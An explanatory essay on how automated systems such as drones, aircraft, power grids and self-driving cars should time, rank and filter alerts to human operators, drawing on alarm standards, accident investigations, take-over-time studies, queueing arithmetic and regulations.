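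In an early exercise, 26 students reviewed recorded missions, and 83 per cent of them could not understand or check all the events that happened at once. The researchers then shortened the explanations and showed the long form only when a drone's confidence in its decision was below a threshold. For the main study they recruited 78 online workers, who each watched one of five simulated missions lasting about 90 seconds, and seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. (The exclusions listed in the paper would leave 75 workers, not 78.) The viewers did not control the drones, but described what they had understood when the recording stopped after a drone's explanation.

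In two of the missions, one drone correctly detected a person while another reported mist that wasn't there. With long explanations, 48 per cent of the workers were aware of both events and understood the drones' actions, compared with 64 per cent with short ones. The percentages would fit groups of about 25, so the difference may be only about four people, and the paper gives no significance test for it. On average, people could correctly report four details, which agrees with estimates of working memory capacity.

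The seven experts had similar trouble. One could read the details for only one drone, and another found the alerts "slightly overwhelming to process quickly". One expert wanted the explanations to focus on critical events and thought the weather alert was unimportant. But the mist in those two missions was a false detection, so leaving out the alert would have hidden why a drone had slowed down unnecessarily.

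The short explanations carried a similar risk, because the display used them when the drones were highly confident, and one drone was highly confident about the mist. A filter based on the software's confidence gives the least detail about the mistakes made with the highest confidence. Longer explanations are not safe either, because Agrawal and Cleland-Huang found that people tended to believe an explanation whether or not it was right. In a mission with a single false detection of a person, five of the seven experts accepted it.

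### Limits on alarms and rules for holding them back

Industrial plants have tried to control overload with numerical targets. The best-known guide is EEMUA 191, published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, and revised several times since. In normal operation it recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes. After a serious disturbance, it judges the load by the number of alarms in the first ten minutes:

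| Alarms in ten minutes | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| More than 100 | Excessive, and operators are likely to stop using the alarms |

Three Mile Island and Milford Haven belong in the last row. EEMUA 191 also suggests giving only about 5 per cent of alarms high priority, 15 per cent medium and 80 per cent low, which is almost the reverse of the refinery's ranking.

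The American standard ISA-18.2 defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. It also restricts the word "alarm" to signals that require a timely response, so a message that requires no action belongs in a log. This test is less strict than the one for a decisive artifact, because a signal can require a response the operator was already going to make. Operators may temporarily silence an alarm, and engineers may program the system to suppress it in defined conditions, but the plant must control and document both.

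These targets measure overload but not missing information. A plant can meet them by suppressing useful alarms as well as by deleting nuisance ones, so a designer who adopts such a target also needs to measure omissions, for example as the share of simulated faults in which the display left out a decisive reading. The targets also allow too many alarms for short emergencies. Ten alarms in ten minutes would be manageable in a refinery, but ten in the first five seconds would overwhelm a drone operator.

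Airliners rank alerts as warnings, cautions and advisories, and hold some back depending on the phase of flight. On many Boeing and Airbus aircraft, most cautions do not appear from about 80 knots on the take-off run until the aircraft reaches a certain height, because a pilot who stopped at high speed for a minor fault could run off the end of the runway. The system still shows an engine fire or another fault that may require an immediate decision, and it shows the other messages when the phase is over. Designers who hold back an alert are therefore judging that it cannot change the right action during the next minute.

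A rule for suppressing warnings works only if the system has recognised the situation correctly. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice disrupted its speed measurements and the crew let it stall. The French investigators found that when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the software treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The aircraft was so deeply stalled that this happened repeatedly. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the measured speed rose and the warning came back. The rule prevented false warnings in ordinary flight, but it gave this crew a reason to think that lowering the nose was wrong.

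### Twelve alarms with one cause

Grouping alarms by root cause shortens the list without hiding a separate problem, if the software has found the right cause. In an invented example, a cargo ship is sailing itself towards a harbour entrance at 10 knots when a generator fails, and a supervisor ashore receives twelve alarms within ten seconds.

| Part of the ship | Alarms |
|---|---|
| Power supply | Generator 1 stopped; switchboard A without power; navigation computer on battery |
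| Machines | Steering pump, cooling pump, fuel pump, main radar and engine-room fan stopped |
| Consequences | Low cooling pressure; low fuel pressure; engine power reduced; rudder slow to respond |

The software has a map showing that switchboard A depends on generator 1, the pumps depend on switchboard A, and the rudder depends on the steering pump. For each alarm, it traces these dependencies back to look for a failed part. All the searches end at generator 1, so the display replaces the twelve alarms with one cause and two actions: "Generator 1 lost. Start generator 2. Slow down." At one second per item, the supervisor needs 3 seconds to read this instead of 12. The ship would travel about 46 metres in the 9 seconds saved.

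Now suppose a pipe in the steering system is also leaking oil. The rudder would be slow even with full power, but the rule attributes the rudder alarm to the generator because the steering pump has stopped. The supervisor starts generator 2 and slows down. If the generator needs 20 seconds to start and the rudder should recover within another 10, half a minute passes before anyone has reason to suspect a second fault. The right action was probably to stop or drop the anchor, but by then the ship may be too close to the harbour wall.

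Three checks would make the rule safer. If the rudder alarm came before the generator stopped, the stoppage cannot have caused it, so the rule should keep that alarm separate. Oil level in the steering system does not depend on electric power, so a falling level is evidence of another fault. Once power is back, any alarm that should have cleared but hasn't should move to the top of the screen. The rule needs more than one of these checks because the timing check misses a leak that starts after the generator stops, and the last check works only after power returns.

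The value of grouping depends on how common second faults are. Suppose each second of delay counts as 5 points of harm and overlooking the leak counts as 500. The 9 seconds saved prevent 45 points of harm, so grouping is better only if the chance of such a fault is below 9 per cent. Designers who multiply the two faults' separate probabilities may underestimate this chance, because one event can cause both. On Qantas flight 32, fragments from one engine cut wiring in two places, including the backup for some of the same systems. A map of electrical and hydraulic dependencies would not have shown the connection, because the faults were linked by the path of the debris.

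### Tasks instead of alarms

Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) take grouping a step further in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*. They work for RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage grid, where operators watch dozens of screens and have to work out for themselves how the alarms are connected. Their proposed "hypervision" software would combine the information into tasks on a single screen. Each task would show the problem, such as an overloaded line, with its priority and the time left to solve it. It would also give the background, related events, the people involved, and possible actions with their expected effects. The operator could pause one task to deal with another.

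In one example, it is 7:00 in the morning and forecasts indicate a possible incident at about 8:30 in one area. Only one preventive action is available, and the operator must decide whether to take it within a couple of minutes. A second incident may follow at 9:00 in another area, where three corrective actions are available. A list ordered by clock time or by number of overloaded lines would not show that the first problem needs a decision almost at once while the second can wait. Waiting may even be the best choice for the second, since the forecast problem could disappear by 8:00. But the action in the first area may affect the second, and a screen that shows one task at a time can hide that link.

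Marot and colleagues propose letting operators create, change and reorder tasks to correct mistakes in the automatic ranking. This works when the operator disagrees with a task on the list, but it helps less when the software never created the task, because the operator would have to notice the problem somewhere else. They present the design without testing it on operators, so it is not known whether operators would spot such gaps. Grid operators often have minutes or hours to look. For a drone, the format would have to shrink to one task with its cause, its deadline and one or two actions.

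### Does anyone look for what is hidden?

Designers often defend a short display on the grounds that everything else is one step away, as on Vista's expandable panels. That is a safeguard only if operators take that step under pressure.

In the swarm study, the video streams were on the screen the whole time, so viewers did not have to press a key to see them. When only one event occurred, 81 and 83 per cent of the online workers in the two missions checked the video or mentioned wanting to. When two events occurred together, only about 20 per cent reported looking at both relevant streams. In the single-drone experiment by Gundappa and colleagues, many participants similarly chose to land although a visible icon showed that landing was impossible. People who follow a cue can also miss uncued objects in plain view.

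Missing information can mislead professionals too. The operators at Three Mile Island had other signs that the valve was open, but the indicator light gave them no reason to look for them. The leak ended after a supervisor who had just arrived suspected the valve and had a second valve closed in front of it. The crew of Qantas flight 32, by contrast, went through everything the display showed, but it had five people and most of an hour.

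Hiding information in a list that the operator can open is defensible in slow emergencies with more than one person present, but hardly at all for a lone operator with ten seconds. It also depends on how the display describes what it has hidden. A note such as "Rudder alarm not explained by power loss" gives the operator a reason to open the list, which "11 more alarms" does not, and it takes only a second or two longer to read. The system can also show a hidden item automatically when the operator chooses an action that the item rules out.

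Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose other safeguards for sailors who monitor a submarine's computer network. Their system would estimate how busy the crew is from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby ships, and would hide more low-value alerts as the load rises. It would separately estimate how exposed the network is to attack. The system would hide more alerts during torpedo evasion without outside communications, when load is high and exposure is low, than during a routine communications window, when the opposite is true.

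Conklin and colleagues recognise that such a system could train sailors to approve whatever it decides. They would therefore keep every hidden item for later inspection and require sailors to review a sample periodically. Neither measure would help an operator during an emergency if the system wrongly hid something, but together they could reveal a bad hiding rule before the next emergency. The researchers have not tested the system, and they call the link between the vessel's data and the quality of human review a hypothesis.

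### What the rules require

The US rule on cockpit alerts for large airliners, 14 CFR 25.1322, addresses both missing information and overload. Alerts must give the crew the information to identify an abnormal condition and determine what to do, and the crew must be able to detect and understand them even when several appear together. Manufacturers must rank alerts by urgency and prevent unnecessary ones. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses. If the crew can suppress the attention-getting part of a faulty alert, the cockpit must clearly show when it is suppressed, and pilots must not be able to operate the control by reflex.

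The rule sets no maximum number of alerts and gives manufacturers no guidance on weighing missing information against lost time. It did not fully apply to the 737 MAX because the FAA accepted older standards for some of the alerting system, as it may for a new version of an existing aircraft. After the two crashes, the US Congress required newly certified airliners to have an alerting system that helps crews set priorities. In 2022, Congress exempted the last two versions of the 737 MAX on condition that Boeing add a better check on the angle-of-attack readings and a way to silence a false stall warning. The rule does not cover small drones.

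Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is more general. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its recommendations. The article does not mention time budgets or numbers of alarms. A provider could cite its wording to defend a display that hid the cargo ship's second fault or one that buried the fault among twelve alarms, although both would make anomalies hard to notice.

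These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The listed uses include safety components in the electricity supply, so Article 14 will apply to some power grid software first. The Act leaves cars, marine equipment and most unmanned aircraft to their own safety laws, but lawmakers must take requirements like those of Article 14 into account when writing new rules under those laws.

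## How early must the message come, and when is it too late for one?

The rules on alerts do not specify how many seconds an operator should get. Most measurements come from automated driving, where experimenters let a car drive itself, keep the driver busy with a video or a game, and time how long the driver takes to respond to a take-over request.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 such studies with 520 average take-over times. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. The shortest was 0.69 seconds. The longest, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment in which the request counted down from 60 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study:

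| Change | Effect on average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Phone or tablet in the hand | 1.33 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | 0.29 s slower |
| Second take-over instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual sign alone | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for traffic, sound and vibration come from only a few studies. Age had no consistent effect.

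Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the difference between how fast people can respond and how fast they want to. A driver in no hurry checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat first. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues cite a review in which drivers without time pressure took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer. A long take-over time can therefore be a sign of care, and Zhang and colleagues advise against treating a low average as a design goal. They would prefer sensors that look further ahead.

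An average also hides the slow drivers, who are most likely to crash. Suppose take-over times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. Suppose also the manoeuvre takes 2 seconds.

| Time budget | Drivers who start after it has run out | Drivers who start too late to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 9% | 41% |
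| 7 s | 2% | 9% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 1% |

In practice, the gain from a longer budget would be smaller because drivers would also start later. The published averages also leave out drivers who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues therefore say their results cannot establish which time budget is safe.

### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

A driver can grab the wheel before knowing what is on the road. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, therefore measure take-over time up to the first conscious input, usually when the driver turns the wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10 per cent. They cite research in which the time to get hands and feet ready hardly varied between situations, perhaps because that movement is largely a reflex.

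These limits come from an experiment in *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck et al., 2013). In a moving-base simulator, 32 BMW employees rode at 120 km/h while working on a tablet task. The car ahead then swerved aside to reveal an accident in their lane, and the request sounded either 5 or 7 seconds before they would have hit it. The middle lane was free. The first two rows of the table come from separate measurements with the same two time budgets.

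| Average time after the request | 5 s budget | 7 s budget |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |

With two extra seconds of warning, drivers put their hands on the wheel only 0.3 seconds later but first braked about a second later. They spent roughly half of the extra time deciding and left the rest for the manoeuvre.

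People with 5 seconds braked more and checked their mirrors and blind spot less than people with 7. Three of them made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Gold and colleagues conclude that the shorter budget produced faster but generally worse reactions. The evidence for this is thin, because the analysis included only 15 people with 5 seconds and 13 with 7. The two groups did not differ significantly in how hard they braked or swerved. The evidence is clearer that both groups did worse than people who had been driving manually, and braked or swerved two to three times as hard, so even 7 seconds did not make up for having been away from the task.

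Other experiments have led researchers to recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues list 11 of these experiments, and in eight the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Those eight can show that a budget is too short, but not where more time stops helping. One exception tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and found 10 seconds acceptable.

Driving figures are probably too optimistic for other machines. A driver who looks up sees the crashed cars and already knows how to avoid them. The drone operator cannot see the wind and needs 8.5 seconds to respond, according to the earlier figures.

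An operator who touches the controls may not yet understand the situation, so the system should not give up all control at the first touch. Walch, Lange and colleagues (2015), in *Autonomous Driving*, describe more gradual handovers. The car can hand over speed first and steering later, or let the driver hold the wheel and feel its movements during a countdown. It can also keep monitoring the driver's inputs for a while and soften a dangerous one, such as braking too hard in front of another car.

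### An early alert, a reason and a request

The operator can do much of the reading and thinking before having to act. In a staged message, the system first alerts the operator that something may need attention, then gives the reason, and requests a decision only at the end. Suppose the drone's operator hears a tone 30 seconds before the last safe moment and reads "Wind rising with height" ten seconds later. When the request comes, the operator only has to notice it, confirm the choice and act. The response time falls from 8.5 seconds to 3.5 if the operator used the earlier messages.

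Gundappa and colleagues review several tests of this idea. In a driving experiment by van der Heiden and colleagues, a sound played 20 seconds before the request. Drivers looked at the road more, left their other task earlier and braked faster after the request. Their heart rates also rose less. The benefit came from the extra time alone, because the alert did not explain anything.

In a simulator study, Wiehr and colleagues tested when a car should explain why the driver needs to take over. Drivers most liked a system that explained the problem 30 seconds before the critical point and asked them to take over 15 seconds before it. They also preferred an early warning without a reason to a reason that arrived with the request.

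Walch and colleagues asked 30 people to watch videos while a simulated car drove towards fog at 80 km/h. Some requests to take over came alone, 4 or 6 seconds before the fog, while others followed a two-second alert, "Caution: fog". People took significantly longer to touch the wheel with the alert, but the researchers timed the response from the first warning, so a driver who heard the alert and sensibly waited for the request would have looked slow. Gundappa and colleagues describe the result as a delay caused by an explanation given in parallel with the request, but the alert came before the request.

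The experiment also measured only touching, which took people 1.75 seconds on average. Having 6 seconds instead of 4 made no significant difference. They could do this without knowing about the broken-down car or the sharp bend that sometimes lay 50 metres inside the fog.

Less is known about how long people take to use a reason. In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues had 17 people play a game in which a brief cue showed which colour of coin to collect. Players acted on the cue after 2.58 seconds on average, close to the 3 seconds predicted by a model of attention. A designer could take this as a minimum gap between a reason and the request that follows it. But some players needed longer than the average, a coin's colour needs no interpretation, and nobody was in danger. Two unfamiliar facts about wind and height would take more time.

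A reason given early can also become outdated. If the wind changes direction between the alert and the request, an operator who has already decided to descend may be prepared for the wrong problem. The request should briefly repeat the reason or show what has changed.

### What early requests cost

The further ahead a system looks, the more often it predicts trouble that never comes. In this invented example, losing the drone carries a penalty of 100 points. The last two columns give the average penalty for each real emergency, including the penalty for the false requests that come with it.

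| Request sent before the last safe moment | False requests per real emergency | Operator succeeds | Cost if a false request costs 1 point | Cost if it costs 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.1 | 40% | 60.1 | 61 |
| 10 s | 0.5 | 85% | 15.5 | 20 |
| 20 s | 2 | 95% | 7 | 25 |
| 60 s | 9 | 98% | 11 | 92 |

If interruptions are cheap, it is best to ask 20 seconds ahead. If each one stops important work, 10 seconds is better.

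Sending the message in two stages improves on both. Suppose a false soft alert carries a penalty of 1 point and a false full request carries 10. The system sends the alert at 20 seconds and the request at 10. If the alert gives the operator the full benefit of the earlier start, the penalties are 5 points for lost drones, 2 for false alerts and 5 for false requests. The total is 12, compared with 20 for the best single request under the same 10-point penalty.

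The table assumes that operators keep responding no matter how many false requests they have received. Liang and colleagues cite a warning that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. If they do, the success rate at 60 seconds could fall well below 98 per cent.

### Alarms on a limited budget

A competition for power grid software scored entries on this trade-off. Marot, Donnot and colleagues invited teams to write programs that kept a simulated grid running (*Learning to run a power network with trust*, 2021). The grid had 36 substations, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). About once a day, an opponent program disconnected a line for several hours. An overloaded line switched itself off after about 15 minutes, which could overload other lines in turn until customers lost power.

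The programs also had to warn a human operator before any failure they could not prevent. Each alarm used one unit of an attention budget, which held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 units a day. A program with no units left therefore had to wait 16 hours to raise another alarm.

An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. Later ones would leave the operator no time to study the problem, and earlier ones would be too vague. The ideal was 35 minutes. For a blackout with a valid alarm, the paper gives the score as

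*S* = 100 × (1 − |35 − *m*| / 25) × *F*

where *m* is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout. *F* is 1 if the alarm named the right one of three areas of the grid and 0.67 if it did not. A program scored 100 if it avoided the blackout altogether and −200 if it failed without a valid alarm. The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total, and the cost of running the grid the other 70.

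The published results do not fit this formula. One alarm raised 45 minutes ahead scored 56, but the formula gives 60 if it named the right area and 40 if it did not. Squaring the fraction makes all the results fit, so the organisers probably used that version, which penalises small timing errors less.

In a competition with about 100 participants, the two best programs each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 simulated weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. If the squared formula is right, only one of these nine alarms identified the right area, so the operator would usually have known that trouble was coming but would have looked in the wrong place.

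In six of the seven failures without a valid alarm, the last alarm came only 10 minutes ahead, often after the opponent had cut an important line. In the seventh, the runner-up raised its alarm 75 minutes ahead and then had no budget left to repeat it. The winner used alarms more sparingly, testing sequences of up to four actions and raising an alarm only if none of them relieved the overload. Its budget was below one unit 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the runner-up.

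Marot and colleagues also tried simple alarm rules on two other programs, one that took no action and one that searched for remedies. A rule that checked for overloads after a line was lost gave successful alarms in 14 of 24 simulated months with the first program, but only 10 with the second. A second rule, which also simulated the loss of further lines, raised these figures to 21 and 13. A capable program solves the easy problems and fails at the hard ones, so its failures are harder to predict. Better automation may therefore not give operators more notice, as some designers expect it to.

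No human operator took part, and the budget is only a rough model of attention. A useful alarm uses up as much of the budget as a useless one. The ideal of 35 minutes also depends on the remedy. Marot and colleagues note in their earlier design for grid operators that switching a line is quick, but starting up production can take hours. An alarm 35 minutes ahead would come too late for that remedy.

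### Many machines and few operators

A request that arrives in time is useless if the operator is busy with another. Suppose each drone in a fleet sends a request once an hour on average, at random moments, and one operator needs 30 seconds on average to deal with each. If ρ is the share of time the operator is busy and *s* the average handling time, standard queueing theory gives

average wait = *s* × ρ / (1 − ρ)

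chance of waiting longer than *t* = ρ × e^(−(1 − ρ) × *t* / *s*)

| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait | Wait longer than 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10% | 3.3 s | 7% |
| 60 | 50% | 30 s | 42% |
| 96 | 80% | 120 s | 75% |

With 12 drones, the operator is idle 90 per cent of the time, yet one request in 14 still waits more than 10 seconds. Idle time alone therefore does not show that an operator can take on more drones. If two operators share the requests from 24 drones in a single queue, each is still busy 10 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent of requests wait more than 10 seconds.

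The formulas assume that requests arrive independently. But if a storm hits 12 drones at once, they send 12 requests together, and the last one waits five and a half minutes.

Waymo's driverless taxis ran into this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected about 130,000 customers and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm the choice. Waymo said a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the slow answers added to congestion. The company said the confirmation rule dated from its early operations, and that it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

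The cars that sent these questions could stop and wait for an answer, so these were not emergencies with only seconds to act. But waiting is safe only while few cars do it. One stationary taxi is a nuisance, but dozens stopped at dark junctions can block buses and fire engines.

One answer could have served many cars, since their requests all concerned the same power cut. Requests with different causes have to be answered in some order, and taking the most urgent first can fail. Suppose three drones request help at once, with 6, 12 and 20 seconds left, and each request takes the operator 8.5 seconds. An operator who starts with the most urgent finishes at 8.5, 17 and 25.5 seconds, too late for all three. If the system leaves the first drone to act without the operator, the operator can answer the other two in time, at 8.5 and 17 seconds. The system therefore has to remove requests that nobody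 can answer in time before it ranks the rest by urgency.

### When no message can help

The system finds those requests by comparing the time budget with the shortest realistic response time. With the figures used so far, that time is 4.5 seconds for a drone operator who reads a one-word command and 8.5 seconds for one who reads the wind and altitude. With less than 4.5 seconds, no display can help the operator respond in time. A careful designer would instead use the time within which 95 or 99 per cent of trained operators respond, which is longer.

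When the operator's time runs out, the machine carries out a fallback manoeuvre, a prepared action such as stopping or hovering. If a drone needs 6 seconds to brake and settle into a hover, the software must start the manoeuvre at least 6 seconds before the harm would occur. The original example allowed only 4 seconds for the drone to respond, so reserving 6 seconds for the fallback would cut the operator's time from 13 seconds to 11.

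UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, sets such a sequence in law. Its term for the take-over request is "transition demand". For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop beforehand if the driver does nothing. For an unexpected event, it must come as soon as the car detects the problem. The warning must become stronger within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. Unless there is a severe fault, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before beginning this manoeuvre.

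The regulation originally limited such cars to 60 km/h and now allows 130. If a car keeps its speed for the 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for this manoeuvre, it needs the following distances:

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 202 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

A map can show a motorway exit half a kilometre ahead, but sensors may not recognise cargo that has fallen on the road at that distance. The regulation therefore requires the car to carry out an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver when a collision is imminent.

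Since 2014, the US Air Force has equipped F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. To avoid disturbing pilots who are flying low on purpose, it waits until only an immediate recovery will avoid the ground. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot, who can also override it. Earlier systems gave only a warning, which can't help an unconscious pilot. During a 2016 training flight over Arizona, a student passed out in a tight turn and his aircraft dived towards the ground. His instructor shouted over the radio to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft up before the student could respond.

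These examples work because the engineers knew of an action that is nearly always better than continuing. But a drone trying to hover in strong wind may drift into a mountain, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. The fallback may also depend on the sensor that caused the request. When no fallback is safe, the system has to look further ahead or avoid the situation, for example by refusing to fly near mountains in high wind.

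### Who answers for the last seconds

Critics object that a request in the last seconds adds no safety and only shifts the blame to the operator. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

The critics can point to the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before. The test driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge the company. However, the driver's job was to watch the road throughout, and she had been looking at her phone. US regulators also examined 16 crashes in which Teslas hit stationary emergency and roadwork vehicles. On average, Autopilot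 stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact.

The case for late requests is stronger when the person has a control or a view that the machine lacks, such as a second camera. Defenders of late requests argue more generally that a warning is better than silence, and that some reactions are very fast. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people braked 0.87 seconds on average after a red stop sign appeared. One extra second of braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 29 km/h off a car's speed. But those people had a single, known reaction to make, and a car that can show a stop sign can usually apply the brakes itself sooner.

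A late message can therefore be worth sending, but it should not end the machine's own efforts or its maker's responsibility. When a car demands that the person in the driving seat take over, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives that person a transition period, and they are not liable for the way the car drives itself until the period ends. How much this protects them depends on the length of the period. If regulators set it by the average driver, slower drivers would become liable before they were ready.

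Investigators need a record of both when the system first detected the problem and when it alerted the operator. In Tempe, those two times show that the car used 5.4 of the 5.6 seconds before the driver heard anything.
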